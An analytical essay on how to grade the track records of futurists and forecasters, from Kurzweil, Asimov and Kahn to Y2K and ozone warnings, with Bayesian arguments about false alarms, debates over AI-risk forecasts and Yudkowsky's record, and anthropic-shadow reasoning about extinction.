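Kurzweil expects technology to improve faster and faster, and his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he graded 108 of his predictions himself. He called 89 of them entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 essentially correct, together 94% of the total. His admirers often quote 86%, which comes from a longer list of 147 predictions.

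Volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in forecasting, gave him much lower grades. They divided his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine people graded as many statements as they wished on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each worked through the list in a different random order, so that those who stopped early wouldn't all grade the same statements. They rated about as many statements true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but each statement received only about three grades on average.

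The volunteers graded 105 predictions for 2019, again in random order. Thirty-four took part, and 24 graded the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were graded true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The percentages are shares of votes, so 12% "true" doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions came true. If 12% of the graders had called each of the 105 predictions true and the rest had called it false, 12% of the votes would have been "true" even though most graders rejected every prediction. Counting the predictions that came true requires first combining the votes on each one, and there are several ways to do that.

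| Rule for calling a prediction true (1 = true, 5 = false) | Predictions that pass, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median grade is 1 | 6 |
| Average grade below 2 | 8 |
| Most common grade is 1 | 14 |

The first rule gives 3%, but it is stricter than it looks. If 29 of 34 graders call a prediction true and five call it false, the average is about 1.6 and the prediction fails. The last rule gives 13%, but it passes some predictions that many graders rejected. "True" was the most common grade for a prediction that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used, but the average was about 2.5 because some graders called it false. The graders probably had different thresholds for "widely used".

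The grader who started from Wikipedia's list of futurists also examined a list of 59 Kurzweil predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure. He counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written, and four (7%) met that standard. The correct ones tended to be safe, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would end growth. Someone who makes both bold and safe predictions, and is right only about the safe ones, shouldn't get credit for boldness, so this record weakens the common defence that Kurzweil scored low because he was bold.

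Karnofsky places Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine" because he finds the predictions too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He compares the true and weakly true grades with the false and weakly false ones, which is more lenient than counting only the predictions that were true as written. Even so, the grades on the false side outnumber those on the true side by nearly three to one, which is discouraging if the question is whether Kurzweil's picture of 2019 was roughly right.

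### Late predictions and longer horizons

Suppose two people made predictions in 1960. One said that something would happen by 2010, and it happened in 2011. The other said that something else would happen by 1965, and it still hasn't. Both predictions were wrong, but the first would have been far more useful to anyone planning ahead. A grader can record this difference by giving each prediction two scores, one for whether the event has happened at all and one for whether it happened on time.

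It matters whether a prediction was about what is technically possible or about its social effects, because futurists may be better at the first kind. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions and histories of invention, that futurists judged what was technically possible much better than educated opinion of their time did. In his view, they were often too optimistic about dates, though, and were poor at foreseeing the social effects of inventions or which ones would sell. He says a systematic survey would be better evidence. One of his readers gave the example of airships, which people thought of in the 17th century and built in numbers shortly before the First World War. Nearly everyone who wrote about how airships would change war and travel was wrong, according to this reader.

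Predictions should become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and Kurzweil's did. Excluding neutral grades, about half of the grades were favourable for his 2009 predictions, which he published ten years earlier, but only about a quarter were favourable for the 2019 predictions in the same book. However, the two sets were graded by mostly different people, and the 2019 predictions may also have been bolder.

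Comparing different forecasters is more misleading. Asimov, often writing about a date 50 years ahead, was right 44% of the time, a better rate than Kurzweil's at 20 years. Since distant events aren't easier to predict, Asimov must have been a better forecaster, made easier predictions or had more lenient graders, and the hit rates alone don't show which. Karnofsky mentions two other papers on technology forecasts, with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. One covered predictions about military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead. He had read only the abstracts and thought the figures were hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

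Political forecasts seem to lose accuracy much faster than technology forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. The answers to his questions often depended on particular events, such as a revolution that resulted from a series of accidents. Many technology forecasts only predict whether an existing trend will last, so they can remain useful for longer.

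### Giving credit for difficulty

Arb tried to measure difficulty directly, on a scale of 1 to 5. Its scorers gave 1 to predictions that repeated general knowledge, 2 to expert consensus, 3 to speculation that followed a trend, 4 to predictions that were above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 to those that were "prescient, no trend to go off". Karnofsky counts predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult. Subtracting these from the totals also gives the hit rates on easier predictions.

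| | Easier predictions | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 13 of 31 (42%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 115 of 253 (45%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 18 of 43 (42%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The three writers did about equally well on the easier predictions. Nearly all of the difference between Heinlein and the other two comes from the difficult ones, although those samples are small. One of Heinlein's difficult predictions was that we would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

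Asimov and Clarke did better on the predictions rated difficult than on those rated easier, which is odd if the scale measures difficulty. The scorers already knew what had happened, so they may have found a detailed prediction remarkable if it came true and an equally detailed one silly if it failed. It would be better to have scorers rate difficulty using only sources from before the prediction's date, or to have different people rate difficulty and accuracy, though they still couldn't forget what they know about the present.

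A professional forecast from the same period has this problem too. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list in 2002. The grades were "Bingo" for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" for a good one that had too, "Not Yet", "Oops" for one that was just wrong, and "What?" for one that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener were thinking. These counted as 1 to 5, in that order, and Albright called a forecast accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

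About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best grades went to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst went to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright's scale mixes how impressive a prediction was with whether it came true. If seven experts choose "Okay" and the eighth chooses "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the prediction fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If one of those seven had chosen "Bingo" instead, the prediction would have passed. The 45% therefore partly measures how impressive the predictions were, and a simple majority vote on whether each innovation had arrived could well have given a higher figure.

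### Comparing the score with something

A score of 45% looks bad because Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser found a reason to take that figure literally, although they could have meant only that most of the items had a good chance. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept an even bet "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so they must have given every item on the first list a higher probability than that. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 to happen, and the panel accepted about 45.

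Overconfident forecasts can still be useful. Suppose a sceptic in 1967 had given each item on the list a 10% chance. She would have expected about ten to come true, so her forecasts would have been too low by about as much as the list's were too high. If she had denied every item, she would have been right 55 times, more often than the list was. But she could have done that without knowing anything about technology, and she would have missed satellite television and the spread of computers.

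A real record can have the same weakness. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets he counts, largely by betting against people who made extreme claims. His record is good evidence that he can recognise a bad bet, but it doesn't show whether he would have noticed a real change coming.

To judge a hit rate, a grader needs to know what other informed people expected at the time. Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of experts about the same 100 innovations would have provided this, but he knew of none. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested looking up what sceptics said about each prediction and checking whether they were right for the reasons they gave. Someone could still do this from old reviews and letters, though people were more likely to record objections to famous predictions than to obscure ones.

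Without such a comparison, Karnofsky read the predictions and judged them himself. He was impressed by Asimov's 1964 predictions that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and look at photographs on their phone screens. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. He concluded that the record as a whole "looks ... fine", meaning that the three could be called mediocre but not clueless.

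This verdict seems defensible as an answer to the claim that nobody can say anything worthwhile about the world 50 years ahead, but it is weaker support for any particular forecast today. Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts about AI deserve more trust because their authors spent thousands of hours on them, surveyed experts and practised estimating probabilities, while the three writers were mostly guessing. A commenter replied that long reports are often written to look respectable, and guessed that think tanks and consultancies had done somewhat worse than the science fiction writers. *The Year 2000* took five years of work at an institute with a large research staff, and its hit rate was almost the same as Asimov's. The comparison is rough, because the panel used a different scale and judged different predictions, but it gives no sign that the extra work helped. Kahn and Wiener apparently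 had no training in estimating probabilities, though, so the comparison doesn't test Karnofsky's point about practice.

### Grading the same text twice

Another way to check a track record is to have someone else repeat the grading. Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, tried this with language models. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer describes giving OpenAI's o1 model one newspaper article by Asimov and asking it to find the predictions about technology and score them on a rubric like Arb's. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb.

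The four predictions the model missed show that the results depend heavily on what counts as a prediction. Two were about birth rates, which the model may not have classed as technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, and Spicer thinks the model merged them with similar predictions. The number of predictions it found also varied from 12 to 17 between runs on the same article. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17.

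Three disagreements in ten would matter a great deal if they all went the same way, and Spicer says the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's. He had already adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together, and expected more examples to raise the agreement to about 90%. But researchers can't use a model that has learned to imitate Arb's scores to check whether Arb was too generous. The model could still make grading much cheaper, so researchers could apply the same rules to hundreds of writers instead of three.

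### Whether AI has always been "just around the corner"

People who doubt forecasts about AI often say that experts have been promising it within a couple of decades ever since the field began. They can usually quote someone from the period in question, often Herbert Simon in 1965. These quotations show that some prominent people wrongly expected AI soon, but not what most researchers thought, because nobody collects quotations from people who said that AI would take a century or that they had no idea.

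Published opinions about AI have ranged from the view that it is impossible to the view that it is imminent. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that in 1955 very few leading intellectuals apart from Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good thought machines with general intelligence were even feasible, and that more came to think so as computers improved. If so, the usual mistake in 1955 may have been to expect too little of computers. But this too is only an impression. To test it properly, someone would have to choose a group for each decade without knowing their views, such as everyone who spoke at the main conference, and find out what share of them expected AI within 20 years.

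Many statements about AI don't give a date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala sort them into types in a paper hosted by Open Philanthropy. Some are conditional, such as Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Some are plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. Others are claims about obstacles, such as David Deutsch's view that AI requires a new understanding of epistemology. Nobody can grade Hanson's claim until its condition is met, and the fact that AI hasn't arrived by some year is no evidence against Deutsch's. A list of failed AI predictions should therefore include only those that gave a date.

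Grading only the predictions with dates creates a further bias, because the ones with the earliest dates come due first. Suppose that in 1970, three of ten researchers expect human-level AI by 1980, three by 2000 and four by 2050. A critic who grades them in 1985 finds that three predictions have come due and all were wrong. By 2005, six have come due, and all were wrong. She may conclude that researchers always think AI is close, although seven of the ten expected it to take at least a decade and four of those thought it could take up to 80 years.

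The hit rate in this example is zero in both years, and would have been however good the forecasters' methods were, because a prediction that something will happen by a given date can't succeed until it happens. Predictions about many separate events are more informative. The State of AI Report (2026) publishes predictions about the AI industry every year. By July 2026 it had graded 59 of those it made from 2018 to 2024, mostly about particular companies, products and benchmarks, and counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Predictions of human-level AI, however, all concern one event. When a hundred of them fail by the same year, the failures all reflect the same fact, that it hadn't arrived by then. Anyone who has already counted the years without success has taken most of that evidence into account.

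## How much past failures should lower a new forecast

A failed prediction may be evidence about the event itself, if people learned from the failure that the event is harder to bring about than they had thought. It may be evidence about the person who made it, or about the method, in which case it also counts against others who use that method. Or it may show only that people make mistakes, which was already known. Suppose an economist used a chart of house prices to predict a crash in 2015 and was wrong. That failure also counts against a second economist who now predicts a crash from the same kind of chart. It hardly counts against her if she relies on bank records of unpaid loans, and it is no evidence about a geologist's earthquake forecast.

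### What a prediction is worth if its author is often wrong

Suppose a claim has a starting probability of π. A forecaster predicts claims of this kind with probability s when they are true and probability f when they are false. (This f is a rate of false alarms and has nothing to do with the first-trial probability in Davidson's model.) The claim can be true and she predicts it, which has a probability of πs, or it can be false and she predicts it anyway, which has a probability of (1 − π)f. Once she has made the prediction, the probability that the claim is true is

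πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Of 1,000 claims with a starting probability of 5%, 50 are true and 950 are false. If a forecaster predicts 90% of the true claims (s = 0.9) and 30% of the false ones (f = 0.3), she predicts 45 true claims and 285 false ones. Since 45 of her 330 predictions come true, a prediction from her raises a claim's probability from 5% to about 14%. If f is 0.9 instead, she predicts 855 false claims, and 45 of her 900 predictions come true. Because she predicts 90% of claims whether they are true or false, a prediction from her leaves the probability at 5%.

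A terrible record can cancel the weight of a forecaster's prediction. But her prediction makes the claim less likely than it was before only if she makes such predictions more often when they are false than when they are true. A dishonest broker might do this by recommending the shares he wants to get rid of. If he recommends 30% of the shares that will do well and 60% of those that won't, his recommendation lowers a share's chance of doing well from 5% to about 2.6%. Most bad forecasters are more like the boy in Aesop's fable, who cries "wolf" whether or not there is one. His cries give the villagers no reason to think the sheep are in more danger, or less, than on a day when he keeps quiet.

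A forecaster's predictions can be informative even if most of them fail. The forecaster with an f of 0.3 was wrong in 285 of 330 cases, or 86% of the time, yet her predictions nearly tripled the probability that a claim was true. Critics should compare her 86% with the 95% of all such claims that are false. To work out f, they also need to know how many false claims she could have predicted but didn't, which hardly anyone records.

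Past failures matter because they help a listener estimate f, the chance that a forecaster will raise an alarm when there is no real danger. Suppose she thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be selective, with an f of 0.3, or an alarmist, with an f of 0.9. Either kind would predict a real danger 90% of the time. An alarmist is three times as likely to raise any given false alarm, so each false alarm she hears of triples the odds that he is an alarmist.

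| False alarms so far | Chance that he is an alarmist | Probability of his next claim, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 75% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 5.0% |

The first false alarm lowers his credibility the most, and after five he has almost none left. But the table applies only if the listener knows about every occasion when there was no danger, including those when he kept quiet. If there were 20 such occasions and he raised the alarm on only five, he is almost certainly selective, but a critic who mentions only the five false alarms would persuade her that he isn't.

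In one common case, failures do push a claim below its starting probability: when each failed prediction is also a failed attempt. Suppose a company promises every January to have a fusion plant running by December, and each year it fails to build one. If the chance of success was 1 in 20 on the first attempt, the method for counting failed attempts lowers it to 1 in 30 after ten failures. The chance would have fallen just as far if the company had tried and failed without promising anything. The broken promises are separate evidence about whether to believe the company's next promise. At worst, that promise counts for nothing and the chance stays at 1 in 30.

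### Specific failures and the general claim

Suppose some great change could come about by 2075 in ten different ways, each with a 5% chance of happening first. Only one can happen first, so the chance of the change is 50%, but a forecaster who bets on any one way has a 95% chance of being wrong. If ten forecasters each bet on a different way, a critic who looks back at their record will find that nine were wrong if the change happened, and all ten if it didn't.

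Between 1905 and 1913, the great powers of Europe went through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two wars in the Balkans. Someone who predicted a general war each time would have been wrong every time. But the broader claim that the rival alliances would eventually turn some crisis into a general war came true in 1914. By contrast, none of the Cold War's crises led to a nuclear war.

The specific failures count against the general claim, but only gradually. Ruling out one of the ten ways leaves 45 percentage points for the other nine and 50 for no change, so the chance of the change falls from 50% to 47%. After five failures it is 33%, and after nine it is 9%.

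A defender of the general claim can avoid lowering his forecast by thinking of a new way the change could happen whenever an old one fails. Suppose he says 50%, sees five of his ten ways fail, adds five new ones and says 50% again. If he would always do this, no failure could ever lower his figure, and the list of ways was never his reason for it. He can guard against this by writing down a deadline and a total probability at the start, and including in that total the ways nobody has thought of yet. If he gives the change a 50% chance of happening within 50 years, and thinks it equally likely to come at any point in that time, he should lower his figure to 33% after 25 years without it. Finding another way it might happen doesn't justify going back to 50%, because he had already allowed for such discoveries.

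### The coffee argument

People often argue from past failures much less carefully than this. Scott Alexander collected some of their arguments in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He wrote it after reading an argument in a social media thread that there is no need to worry about AI, because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander compares this to arguing that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too.

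He looks for a better argument that people might have in mind. One is that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument using overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that predictions of the end of the world always fail, but the predictions in these examples were that many people would die, and plagues and wars have killed many people. He adds in a footnote that even the fear of coffee wasn't foolish. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and he thinks coffee houses did help cause the revolutions of 1688 and 1789.

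Alexander then admits that his own side also argues from single examples. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, but he concedes that a single example can refute only someone who claims to be completely certain.

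He also considers whether people use such examples to remind others of many similar ones. If so, he argues, someone who brings up coffee has to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He accepts that almost nobody counts cases this way, and that insisting on it would end most arguments. He finishes the essay still unable to say what the people who bring up coffee are thinking.

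They may be thinking about f. If people raise the alarm about coffee, trains and video games whether or not there is danger, alarm about AI is little evidence of danger. This is a good answer to anyone who says that so many people wouldn't be worried about nothing. One of Alexander's readers suggested a narrower rule, that most threats don't materialise if the people publicising them would gain from being believed. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rival's alternating current was deadly. A motive like his is a specific reason to expect false alarms. But neither version of the argument addresses an explanation of how AI would cause harm, and neither can justify lowering the probability of danger below where it started.

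Coffee is also weak evidence that f is high. Suppose a listener is deciding whether 20% of alarms about new products are justified or only 2%. If she picks one old alarm at random and it was false, the likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 80%, or about 1.2 in favour of the lower figure. If she picks 20 at random and all of them were false, the ratio is about 58. But if somebody gives her 20 alarms that he chose because they were false, the ratio is 1, since he could have found 20 in either case. Alexander makes the same point about the war in Ukraine. If someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory reports that Russia has good tanks, we learn almost nothing, because he was bound to find some Russian advantage.

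### Whether people worried about AI have cried wolf

In early 2025, a writer who shares the worry about AI looked for the false alarms that critics had in mind. Critics claimed that people have expected every new technology to end the world, and one venture capitalist gave trains and electricity as examples. The critics also claimed that people worried about AI had already predicted disasters from particular models that turned out to be harmless.

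To assess the first accusation, the writer looked at trains, electricity, nuclear power, the Y2K computer bug and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Victorian doctors wrote in medical journals about "railway madness", which they blamed on the speed and jolting of the carriages, but nobody seems to have thought that trains would destroy humanity. The writer found no such fear about electricity either, after keyword searches and a long exchange with the chatbot Claude. Some people expected the collider to create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and a man in Hawaii sued to stop it in 2008, but physicists had examined the idea and rejected it. The writer concluded that in past cases either the experts weren't worried or the feared harm was much smaller than extinction, which many AI experts do fear.

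This is a fair answer to the venture capitalist, but it doesn't give a rate of false alarms, because the writer chose five famous cases and looked only for fears about the end of the world. Railway madness wasn't that kind of fear, but it was still a false alarm, and some experts believed in it.

For the second accusation, the writer checked several articles and posts that accused people of crying wolf and found that none cited a failed prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of disaster that had proved wrong, and received none that qualified. Some replies did raise embarrassing examples. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society had proposed strict rules for a class of potentially catastrophic models, starting at 10²³ computing operations in training. Developers had already released models above that level without disaster. Another complaint was that OpenAI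 had held back GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, but the company had been worried about misinformation and similar misuse.

The writer acknowledged that the search was weak. Nobody can prove that a prediction doesn't exist, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers tended to be like-minded. The standard was also high, since only specific predictions that had clearly failed counted. A reader mentioned a popular social media account that often exaggerated the results of safety experiments. Exaggeration is another reason to expect false alarms from the same source, though it isn't a failed prediction.

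Much of the audit depends on the distinction between calling for a rule and predicting a disaster. The distinction is sound, because a village can pay a boy to watch for wolves without believing that one will come tonight. But a record of models that caused no disaster can still count against people who only ask for rules. Suppose a campaigner wants outside experts to test every new model because she thinks each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If she is right, there is a 61% chance that 50 models in a row cause none, so such a record would be only weak evidence against her estimate. If she had put the risk at 10% each, the chance would be 0.5%, and the same record would be strong evidence against it. Campaigners should therefore say how likely they think the disaster is when they propose the rule.

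The writer also discussed people who decline to give any date, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two people who did most to develop the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. He thinks AI could improve itself so suddenly that the danger might arrive at any time. The writer understood why people distrust predictions of a disaster whose date can always be pushed back, but noted that many researchers take sudden self-improvement seriously. The writer accepted a deadline for the movement as a whole, agreeing that it will be fair to say people like the writer cried wolf if AI capable of taking control from humans hasn't appeared within ten years at most.

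### The record of one forecaster

The best-known attempt to use one person's record in this debate also concerns Yudkowsky. In 2022 he wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which frightened many readers, partly because they trusted him. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimate more than that of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

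Garfinkel gave six examples, two of which he considered fairly clear. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology that could destroy the planet by 2010. In 2001, he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called the next three examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with little computing power building an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world, but progress since then had depended on enormous amounts of computing and data. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had put too much confidence in his early arguments about AI risk, and later in an argument from the mathematics of rational choice. Sixth, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

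Garfinkel calls the examples in his post cherry-picked, expects that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and puts a 50% chance on eventually wanting to correct something in the post. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky's readers had already heard plenty about the successes.

One critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Others answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. The prediction still counts as a failure, but someone who understands why he was wrong is less likely to repeat the mistake, which is a reason to give his old failures less weight when estimating his present f. Yudkowsky's defenders cite a long series of essays about his early errors. Garfinkel replied that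 the essays were mainly about why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about AI, and that he could find nothing in them about the lesson of having predicted near-term extinction once before.

The critic also noted that the 2001 forecast gave a range of 2005 to 2020 and was presented as only a guess. Another defender recalled that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky expected AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did. If that is right, his record doesn't show a consistent habit of predicting things too early.

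The three disputable examples are a bigger problem for Garfinkel. Yudkowsky and several others who disagree with his critics still think he was right about them. A reader can therefore count them as failures only if she already agrees with Garfinkel about AI, which is what she wanted the track record to help her decide. That leaves two clear failures, both more than 20 years old and picked by someone who was looking for failures. They are a reason to give little extra weight to Yudkowsky's own near-certainty of disaster. They provide very little evidence about how likely disaster is, and Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserved serious attention.

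Another objection came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who argued that Yudkowsky had been early and right about which ideas mattered, and that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record. In his view, people who never said anything bold look better only because there is nothing to check. Ngo would give Yudkowsky's general outlook a good deal of weight after correcting for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. He later compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously, who deserves credit but isn't necessarily the best judge of whether the theory is true.

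Another researcher, Rohin Shah, showed why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing an engineered pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, preventing the pandemic saves it in half of cases. A donor choosing between the two causes would act very differently on these figures. Ngo replied that donors should divide their money among a few coherent outlooks instead of adopting anyone's probabilities, but Shah pointed out that they would still have to decide how much each outlook gets. Shah seems right about donors. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, and someone who understands an argument can judge it directly, with less need to know how often its author has been wrong.

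Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended more fully or dropped his claim about how much to trust Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he found his examples. He still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

### Warnings that people acted on

Some warnings look like failed forecasts because people acted on them. If a forecaster says that a dam will burst unless engineers repair it, and they repair it, the dam's survival doesn't show that she was wrong. In such cases, it is hard to find out what would have happened if no one had acted.

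Y2K is the standard example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Preparing for the change cost about $300 billion according to The Conversation, and $300 billion to $500 billion according to Slate. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes a conference a few weeks after the change at which repair managers compared notes. Of the failures that did occur, 80% were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. The managers were surprised that so little had gone wrong, and none reported more disruptions than expected. Some had been unsure until the last moment. When an audience member asked why the public hadn't been told that the power grid would work, an expert from the electricity industry answered, "We did not know that it would work."

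The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged that most of the money spent on Y2K had been wasted or at least misdirected. His main evidence, in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that countries that did almost nothing had no more trouble than the rest. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares places that did and didn't act on the warning.

But some of those countries had done more than it seemed. Italy appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998 and left him without staff or a budget for months. When he began checking on the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with them, and apparently nobody had told the government. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European engineers helped repair essential equipment, and workers ran power stations by hand where the automatic systems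 were faulty. Many poorer countries had few computers to repair. Even so, people who had worked on the problem in Russia and Ukraine were astonished that nothing went wrong there.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two unprepared countries had a 10% chance of escaping serious trouble if the bug was a serious threat, and a 90% chance if it was a minor one. Their escape then multiplies the odds that the threat was minor by 9. But if other people had quietly repaired the most important systems, the chance of escape under a serious threat might have been 60%, and the odds would be multiplied by only 1.5.

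It makes sense to grade the Y2K warnings in parts. The warning that unrepaired programs would go wrong was correct, since some did. The fear about chips built into machinery was exaggerated. Umpleby reports that fewer of them were vulnerable than engineers had first thought. The prediction that the repairs would come too late was wrong. Small businesses probably didn't need to prepare. Quiggin recounts in *Y2K* that a later American report on the effort concluded they had been right to wait and fix whatever broke. At least one British computer scientist had reached the same view before 2000.

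Nobody can say with much confidence how bad things would have been without any repairs. Umpleby thinks world trade would have been seriously disrupted and many people might have died. According to Computerworld, the consultancy IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion. That is between 14% and 23% of the totals above, far less than the "most" that Quiggin claimed. Governments had little interest in finding out who was right. Quiggin complains that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question, and that 25 years later hardly anyone had changed their mind.

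The date of a warning matters too. A forecaster who warned in 1997 of widespread collapse if nobody made repairs may have been right. By November 1999, American officials had good reason to expect few serious disruptions, and they decided not to evacuate Americans from other countries. Anyone still predicting collapse that December had ignored two years of repairs and deserves a worse grade.

The warning about the ozone layer is easier to grade, because part of the damage appeared before the remedy took effect. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to limit the gases two years later, and the worst never happened. Measurements from aircraft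 flown into the hole in 1987 showed that ozone was lower where a chlorine compound from these gases was higher. The general claim was right, although none of the early models had predicted a hole over Antarctica.

A forecaster's record can depend heavily on how graders count averted disasters. Suppose a forecaster has given ten warnings. Two came true, five were ignored and nothing happened, and people acted on the other three in time. Her hit rate is 20% if those three count as false, 29% if they are left out and 50% if they count as right. Leaving them out is the best default, though a case like ozone depletion can count as a success because scientists observed the harm under way. To get credit for the others, a forecaster has to show that people did something that could have prevented the disaster, and did it in time. If she predicted a national famine, for example, it isn't enough that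 a few of her readers planted vegetables.

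## Limits of base rates for extinction and for unprecedented technologies

Everyone who predicted that the world would end by a date now past was wrong, and many people think this is reason enough to dismiss anyone who predicts it today. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, applies this argument to AI. He imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and will die if they don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, and he gives them almost no weight because the many similar claims people have made have all been wrong so far. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument about overpopulation, global warming and AI, and says that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". But it accepts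 that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post answering Briggs, points out that if a prediction of the world's end had come true, we wouldn't be here to notice. For all we know, it says, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

This reply can help only with predictions that everyone will die. Many people would have survived to see a god come to rule the Earth, or a third of humanity starve, so a critic can count failed predictions of those events. It is less obvious how to count failed predictions of extinction.

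### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) turned the reply into a calculation in *Anthropic Shadow*. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions that must hold for observers to exist.) Suppose a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, has a probability P of happening in some long period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Their example uses a P of 50% and a Q of 10%.

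Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. A catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. At the end of the period, 550 planets still have people on them, and only 50 of those planets have a catastrophe in their past, which is about 9%. In general, the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Only 9% of the surviving planets have a catastrophe in their past, although the true probability was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who estimate the risk from their own history will underestimate it, in this case by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the gap. If nobody could survive it, Q is zero, and no surviving planet has a catastrophe in its past, however high P is. In that case, they argue, we should have no confidence in an estimate based on history.

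In 2005, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's long survival doesn't even let us reject the idea that something typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every 1,000 years.

### Why survival counts as evidence

The percentages are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One reader of the reply to Briggs showed this with an example. Someone starts with a blue tile and flips a biased coin hundreds of times. Each time the coin lands heads, there is some chance that he paints the tile red for good. People who end up with a blue tile will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But anyone who wants to estimate the bias should still just count the heads. The bias affects the tile only through the number of heads, so once that number is known, the tile's colour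 adds no information about the bias.

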